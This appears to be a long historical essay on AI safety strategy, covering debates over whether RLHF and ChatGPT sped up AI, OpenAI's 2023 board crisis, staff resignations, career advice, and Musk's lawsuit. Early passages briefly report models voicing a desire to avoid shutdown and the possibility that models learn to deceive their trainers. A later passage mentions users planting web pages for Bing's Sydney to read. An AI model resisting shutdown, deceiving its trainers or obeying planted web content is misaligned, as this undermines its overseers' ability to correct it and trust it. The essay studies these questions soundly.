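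Some critics thought RLHF was more dangerous than imitation at the same level of usefulness. Christiano thought this was probably false, but he was unsure, and the evidence at the time was thin. A widely discussed essay on how RLHF narrowed the range of a model's answers turned out to be about text-davinci-002, which had learned by imitation rather than RLHF. Anthropic researchers had found that models trained with RLHF expressed more desire to avoid being shut down, but sufficiently large models without RLHF showed much the same behaviour.

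Christiano conceded the most to people who thought that learning from human judgements could never lead to safe AI. If they were right, he wrote, most of the benefits of his work weren't real, and that would be a "pretty powerful argument" against it. But he disagreed with them. He thought the existing arguments made it plausible that models would learn to deceive their trainers, but couldn't raise the probability from 50% to 90%.

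### What ChatGPT's release cost, in weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of added investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF because it was "approximately the only difference" between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

Christiano called the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable. He agreed that releasing ChatGPT might have been a really destructive decision by OpenAI, but thought Habryka's way of assigning credit would explain far more investment than there was. He asked how much would be left to credit to the existence of OpenAI, the invention of the transformer (the neural network design behind modern language models), or the release of GPT-3. Another reader replied that counterfactual effects often add up to more than the total.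 For example, if neither of two founders would have started a company without the other, each one's counterfactual effect is the whole company.

Habryka then worked through his estimate in the comments:

- Total AI investment in 2023 was perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion, including what companies such as Google and Microsoft spent internally.
- It might vary by about half from year to year, depending on the market and on how well products did, which is $100 billion to $250 billion.
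- About half of that variation might depend on products, which is $50 billion to $125 billion.
- ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be between 8% and 20% of the product-dependent part.

A reply pointed out a mistake, though correcting it strengthened Habryka's argument. When causes are independent, their variances (the squares of their typical effects) add up, rather than the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes worth $10 billion each would explain all of it, because 100 × 10² = 100². By that measure, ChatGPT needs to explain only 1% of the variance, a much more modest claim than 8% to 20%.

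Most of the disagreement about money disappeared once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. An extra $10 billion on top of $200 billion to $500 billion is 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he was probably happy to agree to that. Another reader thought the total was too high. At $300,000 in salary and $600,000 in equipment per person, $50 billion would pay for about 55,000 people at a single company, and the largest technology companies had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees each. This reader guessed $50 billion for all the major companies together, which would make the extra $10 billion a larger share.

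An estimate released a few days later put ChatGPT at 100 million monthly users in January. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, which would make it $15 billion, or 3% to 7.5% of the same total.

The two still had to convert money into time. The table also includes a guess that Christiano added to the post much later.

| Who | What the estimate covers | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
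|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Total AI investment 2–5% higher | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano | The same increase for a single year | under 1 week |
| Christiano | OpenAI releasing ChatGPT, compared with not releasing it | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The investment that ChatGPT added, with its effects on racing | 8–16 weeks |
| Christiano (later footnote) | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | a few days |

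Much of the gap between Christiano's estimate of 1 to 2 weeks and Habryka's of 8 to 16 comes from how the money would be spent. Habryka had previously guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. He expected a good part of ChatGPT's $10 billion to go directly toward AGI, so he multiplied its effect by three to five, which turns Christiano's estimate into 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka roughly doubled that again because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to racing, and because he thought the added money would probably raise total investment rather than only displace other spending.

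They also disagreed about what would have happened without ChatGPT. Christiano thought it made such an impression because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and he thought they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If Christiano was right, ChatGPT made people notice at most about 15 weeks sooner, and probably brought powerful AI forward by less than that. Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks would then be hard to justify, unless GPT-4 would have made much less of an impression without ChatGPT before it, or the race between Google and Microsoft had lasting effects of its own.

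All of these figures are guesses, and Habryka said his weren't enormously far from Christiano's. Both thought the number of new competitors might matter more than the weeks. Habryka considered Microsoft and Google much less careful than the existing AGI laboratories, and expected regulation to be far harder with both companies committed to AI. A reader replied that big companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals more, and that a run of startling products might make the public want regulation.

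### Why Christiano's days are not Habryka's weeks

Christiano's footnote responds to people who had interpreted the post in very different ways. As a wild guess, he put himself among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top 10, because of his work on RLHF and early language models. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

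Christiano's few days and Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks measure different things, so they don't show that the two men disagreed by a factor of twenty or so. Christiano's footnote is about his own work over several years, while Habryka's figure is about one product, whoever deserves the credit for it. If the time lost to ChatGPT was 12 weeks and RLHF accounts for half of it, RLHF's share is six weeks. If there was only a 10% chance that, without the early work, nobody would have had an equally good method in time, the expected time lost to that work is about four days. With an 80% chance, it is almost five weeks. These probabilities are invented, but they show that someone could accept Habryka's figure for ChatGPT and still end up near Christiano's figure for his own work.

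Christiano also argued that losing a week in 2018 did little harm, because people were doing so little to reduce AI risk at the time. This is right if safety work grows in step with AI progress, so that everything afterwards happens a week earlier. But if safety work grows with time, regardless of AI progress, the week is lost at the end, when far more people are working on the problem.

### Would imitation have sold as well?

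Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if it had been trained on good examples instead of with RLHF. If so, RLHF deserves little of the credit or blame for ChatGPT's success. He thought it mattered more that ordinary people could easily use ChatGPT and that it was built for conversation. He had seen only modest improvements from text-davinci-002 to its RLHF-trained successor, text-davinci-003.

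Other readers had mixed experiences. One had run small Turing tests with text-davinci-002, found the results unimpressive, and felt on the day ChatGPT came out that it was clearly better at dialogue. Another found ChatGPT about as good as text-davinci-003, but more annoying. There was also confusion over terms, because some people count repeated training on a model's own top-rated answers as a kind of reinforcement learning, which would make the supposed alternative to RLHF a form of it.

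The InstructGPT experiments are better evidence than these impressions, and Ngo used them against Christiano in *What just happened?*. But Ngo cites the small InstructGPT's win over the full-sized GPT-3, which was about a hundred times larger, and wrongly describes GPT-3 as a model trained by imitation. The relevant comparison is with a model of equal size trained by imitation, which InstructGPT also beat. Ngo later accepted that the hundredfold figure might shrink a lot after allowing for training that catered to the contractors' tastes, but still found it suspect that Christiano's retrospective hadn't discussed the result.

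In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. It became known by its internal name, Sydney, and for its hostile and erratic answers. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without using OpenAI's RLHF methods. Habryka saw Sydney as a test of the next best technology after RLHF, and he thought the result looked "economically unviable". He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with only more supervised training, its failures would remain much worse than ChatGPT's.

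Sydney differed from ChatGPT in too many other ways to isolate the effect of RLHF. It could search the web, and some users deliberately planted pages for it to find. It also ran on an early version of GPT-4, as Microsoft confirmed in March. A commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because it repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither was trained with RLHF. Habryka agreed that poor data was a plausible explanation. In 2026, Ngo nevertheless cited Sydney as important evidence and stated as fact that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF.

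Sydney is still a useful example of how bad answers can stop a company from selling a chatbot. One commenter suggested that RLHF is only modestly better than imitation at producing good answers, but much better at preventing bad ones. This would explain why Christiano saw small differences on ordinary tasks while Habryka saw a large commercial effect. A company that offers a chatbot to millions of people has to worry about its worst answers. Imitation would probably have produced a chatbot that people enjoyed, but it's less clear that a large company would have been comfortable releasing it to everyone.

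### Who else would have built it?

Christiano thought someone else would probably have developed RLHF if he had not. He believed that John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT. Schulman was a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3, and Christiano thought he would have developed RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing a commercial obstacle. Christiano doubted this because Schulman wanted to make useful things.

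Habryka wanted to see an RLHF team with no ties to Christiano's circle. He didn't count Anthropic, because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Laboratories focused on capabilities had had plenty of time to set up such a team. Habryka wrote that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but it was about two and a half years, which strengthens the point.

*What just happened?* adds history that supports Habryka. Irving led the work on Sparrow at DeepMind after leaving OpenAI, so safety researchers were behind all three early assistants. Hassabis had expected RLHF to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy", but he said afterwards that a real chatbot needed it. If the head of a leading laboratory didn't expect RLHF to work, its adoption was less inevitable than Christiano suggested.

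Christiano and Habryka could still both be right. Any one of these researchers could probably have left without delaying RLHF much, because the others were working on it, but the delay might have been considerable if all of them had refused to work on it. Christiano's estimate of a few days is for one person, and Habryka's complaint is more convincing when applied to the group.

### The overhang argument

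Christiano also argued that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer. Progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt when they realized their mistake. He would much rather the training of a transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because lower initial spending leaves more room for a sudden increase. He also expected most of the useful safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous. He thought these effects together cancelled most of the benefit of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF.

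Suppose that without RLHF there would be ten quiet years and then two years with nearly dangerous systems, and that with it there would be eight quiet years and then three late ones. If one late year is worth *w* quiet years to safety researchers, they get the equivalent of 10 + 2*w* quiet years without RLHF and 8 + 3*w* with it. RLHF is better for them whenever *w* is above 2, even though dangerous AI arrives a year sooner. But this depends entirely on RLHF adding a third late year. If the last stage takes two years either way, they just lose two quiet years.

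A reader defending the argument under *What just happened?* explained why the last stage might take longer. If systems reach a given level of capability earlier, the world has less computing power at that point, so each further step takes more time.

Ngo had several objections to the overhang argument, besides the general one that early progress compounds. Ngo wrote that people have always found it suspicious when someone does a worrying thing now so that others will do less of it later. Sam Altman also used the argument, telling Ngo in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would help with a potential overhang of computing power. He then planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add computing power.

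The supply of hardware has also turned out to be less fixed than the argument requires. Ngo cites a figure that AI investment made up 39% of US real economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. The reader who defended the argument conceded that impressive AI products might undermine it by attracting investment in hardware. This is a serious problem for anyone using the argument to defend RLHF, because ChatGPT was such a product. Another reader replied that the race for hardware would have begun eventually, and would have gone faster if it had begun later.

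Ngo's other objection was about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without needing more chips. Ngo doesn't expect this to happen, but points out that Christiano and other safety researchers now take it seriously. If they are right, a shortage of chips wouldn't slow AI in the final stage, and using up spare hardware early brought the dangerous period closer for little benefit. Defenders answered that even a software-only singularity would go more slowly on fewer chips. One critic accepted this, but thought the singularity would probably come while spending on hardware was growing fastest, in which case the attempts to use up spare hardware were "approximately pessimally timed".

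Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they can't easily judge), agreed with part of this. He wrote that the overhang arguments seemed "bad or half-baked in retrospect", and thought the software-only singularity was a good example. But he thought Christiano's other arguments mostly held up, including the decision to try RLHF before more elaborate methods. If researchers had started with debate and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have told whether the debate itself helped or only the human judgements that came with it. Marks's concession is more persuasive than his defence, because he works on the successors to RLHF and so has reason to think well of it.

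Without the overhang argument, Christiano can no longer dismiss most of the harm from the speed-up. He can still argue that the speed-up was small, that someone else would have caused it, and that the research was worth the harm.

### What people did differently in 2023

Habryka made the most visible change when Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization he leads, closed an office in Berkeley that it had run since August 2021 for people working on existential risk and related subjects. Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the office, which cost about $110,000 a month in rent, food and contractors. On 26 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace told users that it would close. They announced the closure publicly in the *Open and Welcome Thread February 2023* (2023), and the office shut on 24 March.

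*Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* gives their reasons. Habryka had come to doubt that helping the safety community grow was good for the world, and thought the chance of harm was too high to justify the effort. When someone asked how the office could be harmful, he began with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed in November 2022 and whose founder was a major effective altruist donor. He then listed more specific worries, starting with RLHF's effect on investment, where he linked to his argument with Christiano. The others included Anthropic's plans and the community's attention to public relations. Pace added practical reasons, such as the difficulty of running two sites.

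Money may also have played a part in the closure. Lightcone had received funding from the FTX Future Fund in 2022, according to *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, though the announcement didn't mention a shortage. The closure was a correction, and a fast one if ChatGPT prompted it, but Habryka's doubts predated ChatGPT. He was changing course on his own community-building; he had opposed RLHF all along. The change was also limited, since Lightcone kept the Rose Garden Inn, a hotel it had bought with a loan of about $16 million from Jaan Tallinn, and Habryka thought he might well return to community-building with new conviction.

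Some researchers kept ideas to themselves. At a retreat in early 2023, Jan Kulveit's group in Prague, which studies the alignment of complex systems, discussed several ways to get more out of language models, including giving them space to write out their thinking and building better software around them. In a comment on *What just happened?*, Kulveit recalled that these looked like easy ways to advance capabilities, so the group wrote nothing about them and worked on other things. It got almost no credit for this, and for some years had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Kulveit thought pursuing the ideas might have made those involved richer and more famous.

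By 2023, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute already kept its work private by default, and one researcher had urged EleutherAI, a group that built open language models, not to publicize the trick of having models reason step by step. That researcher is no longer sure it made any difference. LessWrong users wrote more about the risks of publishing alignment research in spring 2023, but there is little evidence that many of them changed what they published.

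The leading laboratories continued to use RLHF. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* described their best plan in 2023 as pushing methods like RLHF as far as they would go, then using the resulting AI systems to help supervise more capable ones. Christiano remained excited about improving RLHF, though he warned against treating every advance in it as an advance in alignment. Among the method's developers, Irving later came closest to a correction. In a post on why he joined the AI Security Institute, he wrote that safety work in laboratories also speeds up AI. He still thought the arguments for doing it were correct in many cases, but had found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

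## 2023 to 2026: attempts to change OpenAI's course

Open Philanthropy took a seat on OpenAI's board in 2017, and many safety-minded people joined the company, partly in the hope of steering it if it became reckless. Some of them began trying to do so in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive. Researchers also resigned and criticized the company in public. A careers group reconsidered whether to recommend jobs there, and opponents of a corporate restructuring asked state officials and the courts to intervene.

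### The board dismisses Altman

On paper, the non-profit's board could act as it chose. The non-profit controlled the for-profit arm created in 2019, and the board's independent members held no shares. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, later testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about this structure because it seemed designed to resist investor pressure, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

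By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, counted three directors focused on AGI safety, evidently Sutskever, McCauley and Toner. With D'Angelo, those three had a majority.

On 17 November the four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. In their announcement (OpenAI, 2023), they said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

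By mid-2024, Toner had publicly given several reasons for firing Altman. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had repeatedly given it false information about safety processes. More came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). At the board's request, he had compiled a 52-page document in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Toner attributed the firing to a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than to a single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy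 businessperson’*, 2026). She also repeated the ChatGPT example under oath.

Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, gave the example most directly related to safety. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. Murati testified that Altman's statement was false.

WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI's next board hired to investigate the dismissal, concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. The evidence doesn't support the common description of the dismissal as an attempt to slow AI down. Concerns about trust and concerns about safety are hard to separate completely, because a board that can't believe what it hears about safety reviews can't do much about safety. Still, the directors were trying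 to restore their ability to supervise the company, and it is unclear what they would have done with it.

### Why the dismissal failed

Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year, announced within days that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. It was also ready to hire other OpenAI staff. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but the merger did not happen. Sutskever then changed sides and signed the letter. He later said he had hoped to keep the company from being destroyed.

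On 21 November, four days after dismissing Altman, the board agreed to take him back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. In messages to staff, included in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor also promised Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board. According to *Ilya Sutskever stands by his role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the dismissal "amateur city" and testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two.

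Some people opposed the board for safety reasons. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI at OpenAI, told the jury that she had signed the letter only because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. The directors had the authority to remove Altman, but they couldn't stop employees from leaving for Microsoft, where they could have continued the same work without a non-profit board above them.

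The board also handled the firing badly. WilmerHale found that it rushed, gave key stakeholders no warning, and gave Altman no chance to answer its concerns. The board hadn't expected to destabilize the company. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation without details, while Sutskever's 52 pages of evidence stayed private. Publishing part of it might have won over some employees, though many also had a financial stake in OpenAI's survival.

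The delay in removing Altman may have mattered more than how the board handled his removal. Sutskever had begun thinking about it by November 2022, when ChatGPT was new or not yet out and Microsoft had not made its $10 billion investment. OpenAI would have been a much less valuable company to fight over. But the four directors who later voted to remove Altman could not have outvoted the others then, because the board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left during the year, which gave the four a majority just as using it became much more dangerous. The board had always had the right to dismiss the chief executive, but nobody could tell how effective that right still was until the board tried to use it.

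Altman disputes the directors' account. At the trial he spoke of "misunderstandings" and said he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

In March 2024 the new board declared full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat. OpenAI announced that the board had also added three directors, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for staff. These changes were useful, but the board published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings, so outsiders can't check them against what the witnesses said in 2026. Toner and McCauley replied that they had told the investigators "deception, manipulation, and resistance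 to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

### Resignation and public criticism

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, quit in April 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned the following month. They had led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had at the time, but the team reportedly didn't get it, according to 80,000 Hours' guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, rewritten August 2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team after the two men left.

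Kokotajlo told Goldman that by August 2024 only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained, which means nearly half had left. Those who left included John Schulman, the co-founder who had worked on ChatGPT, and Jeffrey Wu, who had worked on the book summaries and InstructGPT. The count is one critic's estimate, and some of those who stayed moved to teams where they could do similar work. Kokotajlo said nobody had coordinated the departures and people were "sort of individually giving up".

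The resignations were a weak way to put pressure on the company. In November 2023, more than 750 people had threatened to leave together and got what they wanted within days. All 30 AGI safety staff would have been about 4% of that number, and those who left did so one at a time over several months. Each departure also left fewer people inside to object to the next decision. Kokotajlo told Goldman he regretted not leaving before the board crisis, when he had already begun to consider it.

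Public criticism did achieve one clear and quick success. Until May 2024, OpenAI put financial pressure on departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company or reveal that the agreements existed. When this became public, the outcry made OpenAI stop. The agreements had probably delayed other corrections for years, because outsiders could easily mistake a former employee's silence for approval.

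The resignations did not reverse the wider trend that the critics complained about. In late 2024 OpenAI dissolved Campbell's team, AGI Readiness, and she left. She testified that it would be hard for OpenAI to achieve its mission "without that kind of work being done", but also that Musk's xAI probably took a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

OpenAI denied neglecting safety. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and welcomed rigorous debate about the risks. In May 2024 OpenAI formed a committee to advise on safety and security, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. These steps gave safety a formal place in the company's decisions, but they didn't address the complaint about the promised computing power.

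Kokotajlo, one of the people who resigned, said he had learned useful things at OpenAI and "probably made a positive difference". He described a plan from 2022 in which AI companies would test their systems for long-term dangers and promise to act if the systems crossed certain thresholds. Governments could then use those promises as a model for laws.

Voluntary safety practices were easier to win from inside OpenAI than support for binding rules. The company adopted its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tracks catastrophic risks, after Anthropic had published a similar policy. But in August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, and Kokotajlo called this "a betrayal of the plan".

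According to Goldman, AGI safety researchers also developed some of the most effective ways to stop current models from writing malware or helping people make biological weapons. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* credits OpenAI's current staff with winning clarifications and commitments about the company's political activities by raising concerns. It also points to what people did after leaving OpenAI. Jade Leung, who had led governance work there, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast.

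These are real benefits, though it is hard to say how many of them required working at OpenAI. The 2026 testimony clearly did. Toner, McCauley, Murati and Campbell could describe how the company had made decisions because they had been there. Their evidence was still useful to the public more than two years after the board crisis, when none of them had any power over OpenAI.

### Whether to send people to OpenAI

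80,000 Hours advises people on how to do good with their careers and runs a job board that many effective altruists use. Its largest funder is the former Open Philanthropy. In June 2023, the version of its advice posted as *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as "reasonably inclined towards safety". 80,000 Hours was unsure whether any of them would do more good than harm, and left readers to judge. In February 2024, three months after the board crisis, a member of its staff still defended listing non-safety jobs at AI companies, saying they were the best career step for some people.

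One critic emailed 80,000 Hours about these listings in May 2023 and raised the matter publicly in February 2024. By the critic's account, staff removed one listing each time and otherwise pointed to their published articles. The resignations of 2024 had more effect. 80,000 Hours decided in May 2024 to revise its advice, explaining on the EA Forum that events over the previous year had made it more concerned (80,000 Hours and Koehler, 2024). Around the same time, it limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work.

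In July 2024 an EA Forum user published a long post asking 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board altogether, citing the broken promise of computing power, the secret agreements and Toner's complaints about Altman. The user accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI, but thought that resisting the company's culture and keeping sight of the long-term dangers took unusual skill, and that a job board would send people who lacked it. The user also thought OpenAI should have to show that it deserved such recruits through actions that required real sacrifice, and that an apology from Altman would not be enough.

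The head of the job board agreed that OpenAI had behaved manipulatively and no longer trusted it to put existential safety first. But the job board existed to help people find useful work, and a listing was not an endorsement of the employer. Even a reckless company wants to stop rivals from stealing its models, and the world is safer if it succeeds. Safety researchers could also do important work there, even with less power than the people who built the products.

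The two sides disagreed most about how an outsider could tell a real safety job from one that only had the label. The post estimated a 60% chance that an advertised role in "alignment science" was mainly capabilities work. The head of the job board relied on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams and didn't expect them to be outright lies, but also named evidence that would count against a team, such as publishing no relevant safety research within about a year. That is better than trusting the description indefinitely, though a team could publish good papers and still spend most of its time improving products.

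Another commenter argued that anyone who needed a job board to hear about OpenAI was unlikely to contribute much to safety there, and that the listing would mainly reassure people who already knew of the company but had doubts about joining. This is a good argument against the listing, but it also implies that removing it would mainly withdraw 80,000 Hours' approval, since OpenAI would lose few good candidates. Ben Hoffman had raised the same worry in 2017 about the approval implied by Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

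80,000 Hours kept the safety and security jobs and changed its disclaimers. The guide it published that August advised readers to avoid most jobs at leading AI companies unless they were very confident in the company's leadership. It also rejected the common argument that taking a harmful job does no harm because someone else would take it. The company offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, and more applicants let it get more work done.

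On its *OpenAI* page, 80,000 Hours said by March 2026 that it did "not recommend almost any roles" at the company, but the page also listed 30 open positions there in safety, policy and security. Listing them is consistent with the group's view that a few jobs can reduce risk even at a company that increases it.

This was a correction, since the group changed both its stated opinion and what it listed. It came about a year after the first email and three years after the staff who founded Anthropic left OpenAI. The effect of such advice on an employer depends on how much the employer needs the people who follow it. In 2017 a small group of researchers could make a large difference to OpenAI, but by 2024 it was one of the most famous companies in the world and could recruit almost anywhere.

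### The restructuring

From 2024 OpenAI sought to end the non-profit's direct control of the business, which would have left the company freer to pursue profits for shareholders. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked the court to let them take part in Musk's lawsuit against the change, arguing that OpenAI was abandoning its non-profit mission, according to Sina's *OpenAI前员工怒批奥尔特曼满口谎言* (2026).

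The following month, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said the non-profit would keep control. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. The non-profit kept about 26% of the company and Microsoft got about 27%, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained safety conditions as part of approving the change.

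The opponents had therefore won a compromise. State officials could secure it because OpenAI needed their consent, which gave them leverage the departing researchers had never had. But the non-profit's main remaining power is to appoint and replace the company's directors, and the events of November 2023 showed that formal authority may achieve little when staff and investors resist it.

OpenAI argues that the non-profit has done very well. Altman testified that hard work had created an "extremely large charity". One of the company's lawyers put the non-profit's stake at $200 billion and asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, whether the non-profit lacked the money for any part of its mission. Schizer answered that it could have had more, because he thought it had given up significant value in both the 2023 Microsoft deal and the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing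 what it got in return. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and his opinion was based on facts they hoped to prove.

This argument was mostly about whether the non-profit got a fair price. But the safety community had valued the non-profit because it could, in principle, tell the company to stop. It isn't clear that even $200 billion could buy back that power, though it could pay for a great deal of safety research.

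### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in February 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the charitable purpose for which he had given $38 million. He wanted the court to undo the restructuring, remove both men from their posts and award $150 billion in damages to the non-profit. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever, that Musk had known this, and that he was suing because he had failed to get control and now owned a competitor.

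The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments.

The case depended on when Musk should have known how far OpenAI had changed. He said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing its $10 billion investment. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the company had announced both the for-profit arm and Microsoft's first $1 billion in 2019. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the law allowed three years to sue. Counting from March 2019, when OpenAI created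 the for-profit arm, the deadline would have passed in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release.

To meet the filing deadline, a donor would have had to sue while OpenAI was still a fairly obscure laboratory and the damage was mostly hypothetical. Few donors would sue an organization they had recently supported. The same deadline would presumably have been a problem for Open Philanthropy if it had wanted to bring a similar claim.

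Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. The verdict did not settle whether donors can challenge this kind of conversion at all. The usual legal view is that state officials are responsible for enforcing a charity's purpose, and California's attorney general had declined to join Musk's case.

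## The dispute over whether alignment research as a whole sped up AI

Critics of OpenAI had mostly asked whether safety-minded people could restrain the company, but in August 2026 Richard Ngo examined what those people had built there. In the first posts of a planned series of five, Ngo argues that the founding of the laboratories, Open Philanthropy's grant and RLHF were parts of one strategy that pushed AI forward. The second post, *What just happened?*, covers the three leading companies. Ngo says so much of their alignment research also made AI more capable that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning.

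### Scaling up for safety's sake at OpenAI

The first GPT, in 2018, was mainly Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever's project. Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team, pushed to build much larger successors, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and said alignment was a large part of the reason. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a model capable of "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Geoffrey Irving, who agreed with him, told Sebastian Mallaby that the team had struggled to get language models to follow instructions, and then thought, "let's just make the language models stronger".

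The researchers were right that their alignment work needed larger models. Christiano later admitted that debate and task-splitting took models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. But the same argument can always justify more scaling, because anything a laboratory's largest model can't do becomes a reason to train a bigger one. Amodei later led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips. Ngo believes Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China, which would justify scaling whether or not it helped alignment.

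Christiano's part is easy to overstate. Mallaby lists him with Amodei and Irving as favouring the "aggressive scaling" that started the race. But Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo believes he opposed the strategy inside OpenAI. Ngo still criticizes him for not saying so in public. Outsiders knew Christiano as the most thoughtful advocate of alignment by practical experiment, so his presence made OpenAI's whole direction look better to them. Ngo adds that most alignment researchers at OpenAI, Ngo included, did no better.

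Ngo retracted one charge against Amodei. In 2020 Amodei's team published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how a language model's performance improves as its size, data and computing power increase. The paper did a lot to convince academic researchers that AGI was plausible, and Ngo cited it as proof that Amodei would not hold back even a result that obviously sped up AI. He had inferred this because Amodei led the team and was the paper's senior author. Readers then pointed out that OpenAI had kept the work unpublished for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed releasing it. After the retraction, Ngo was still puzzled about how the paper came out if the team's leader was against it. The second-hand report may be wrong, but the delay alone undermined the accusation.

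*What just happened?* also connects ChatGPT with WebGPT, a model that searched the web. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, remembers John Schulman presenting WebGPT as alignment research because a model that can look things up will be more honest. This attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. ChatGPT then inherited much of WebGPT's code, and someone who was around the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Another researcher, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI then, commented that they had told everyone involved that the honesty argument was obviously poor. So there were objections inside the company more than a year before ChatGPT came out, but outsiders did not hear them.

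### DeepMind turns to language

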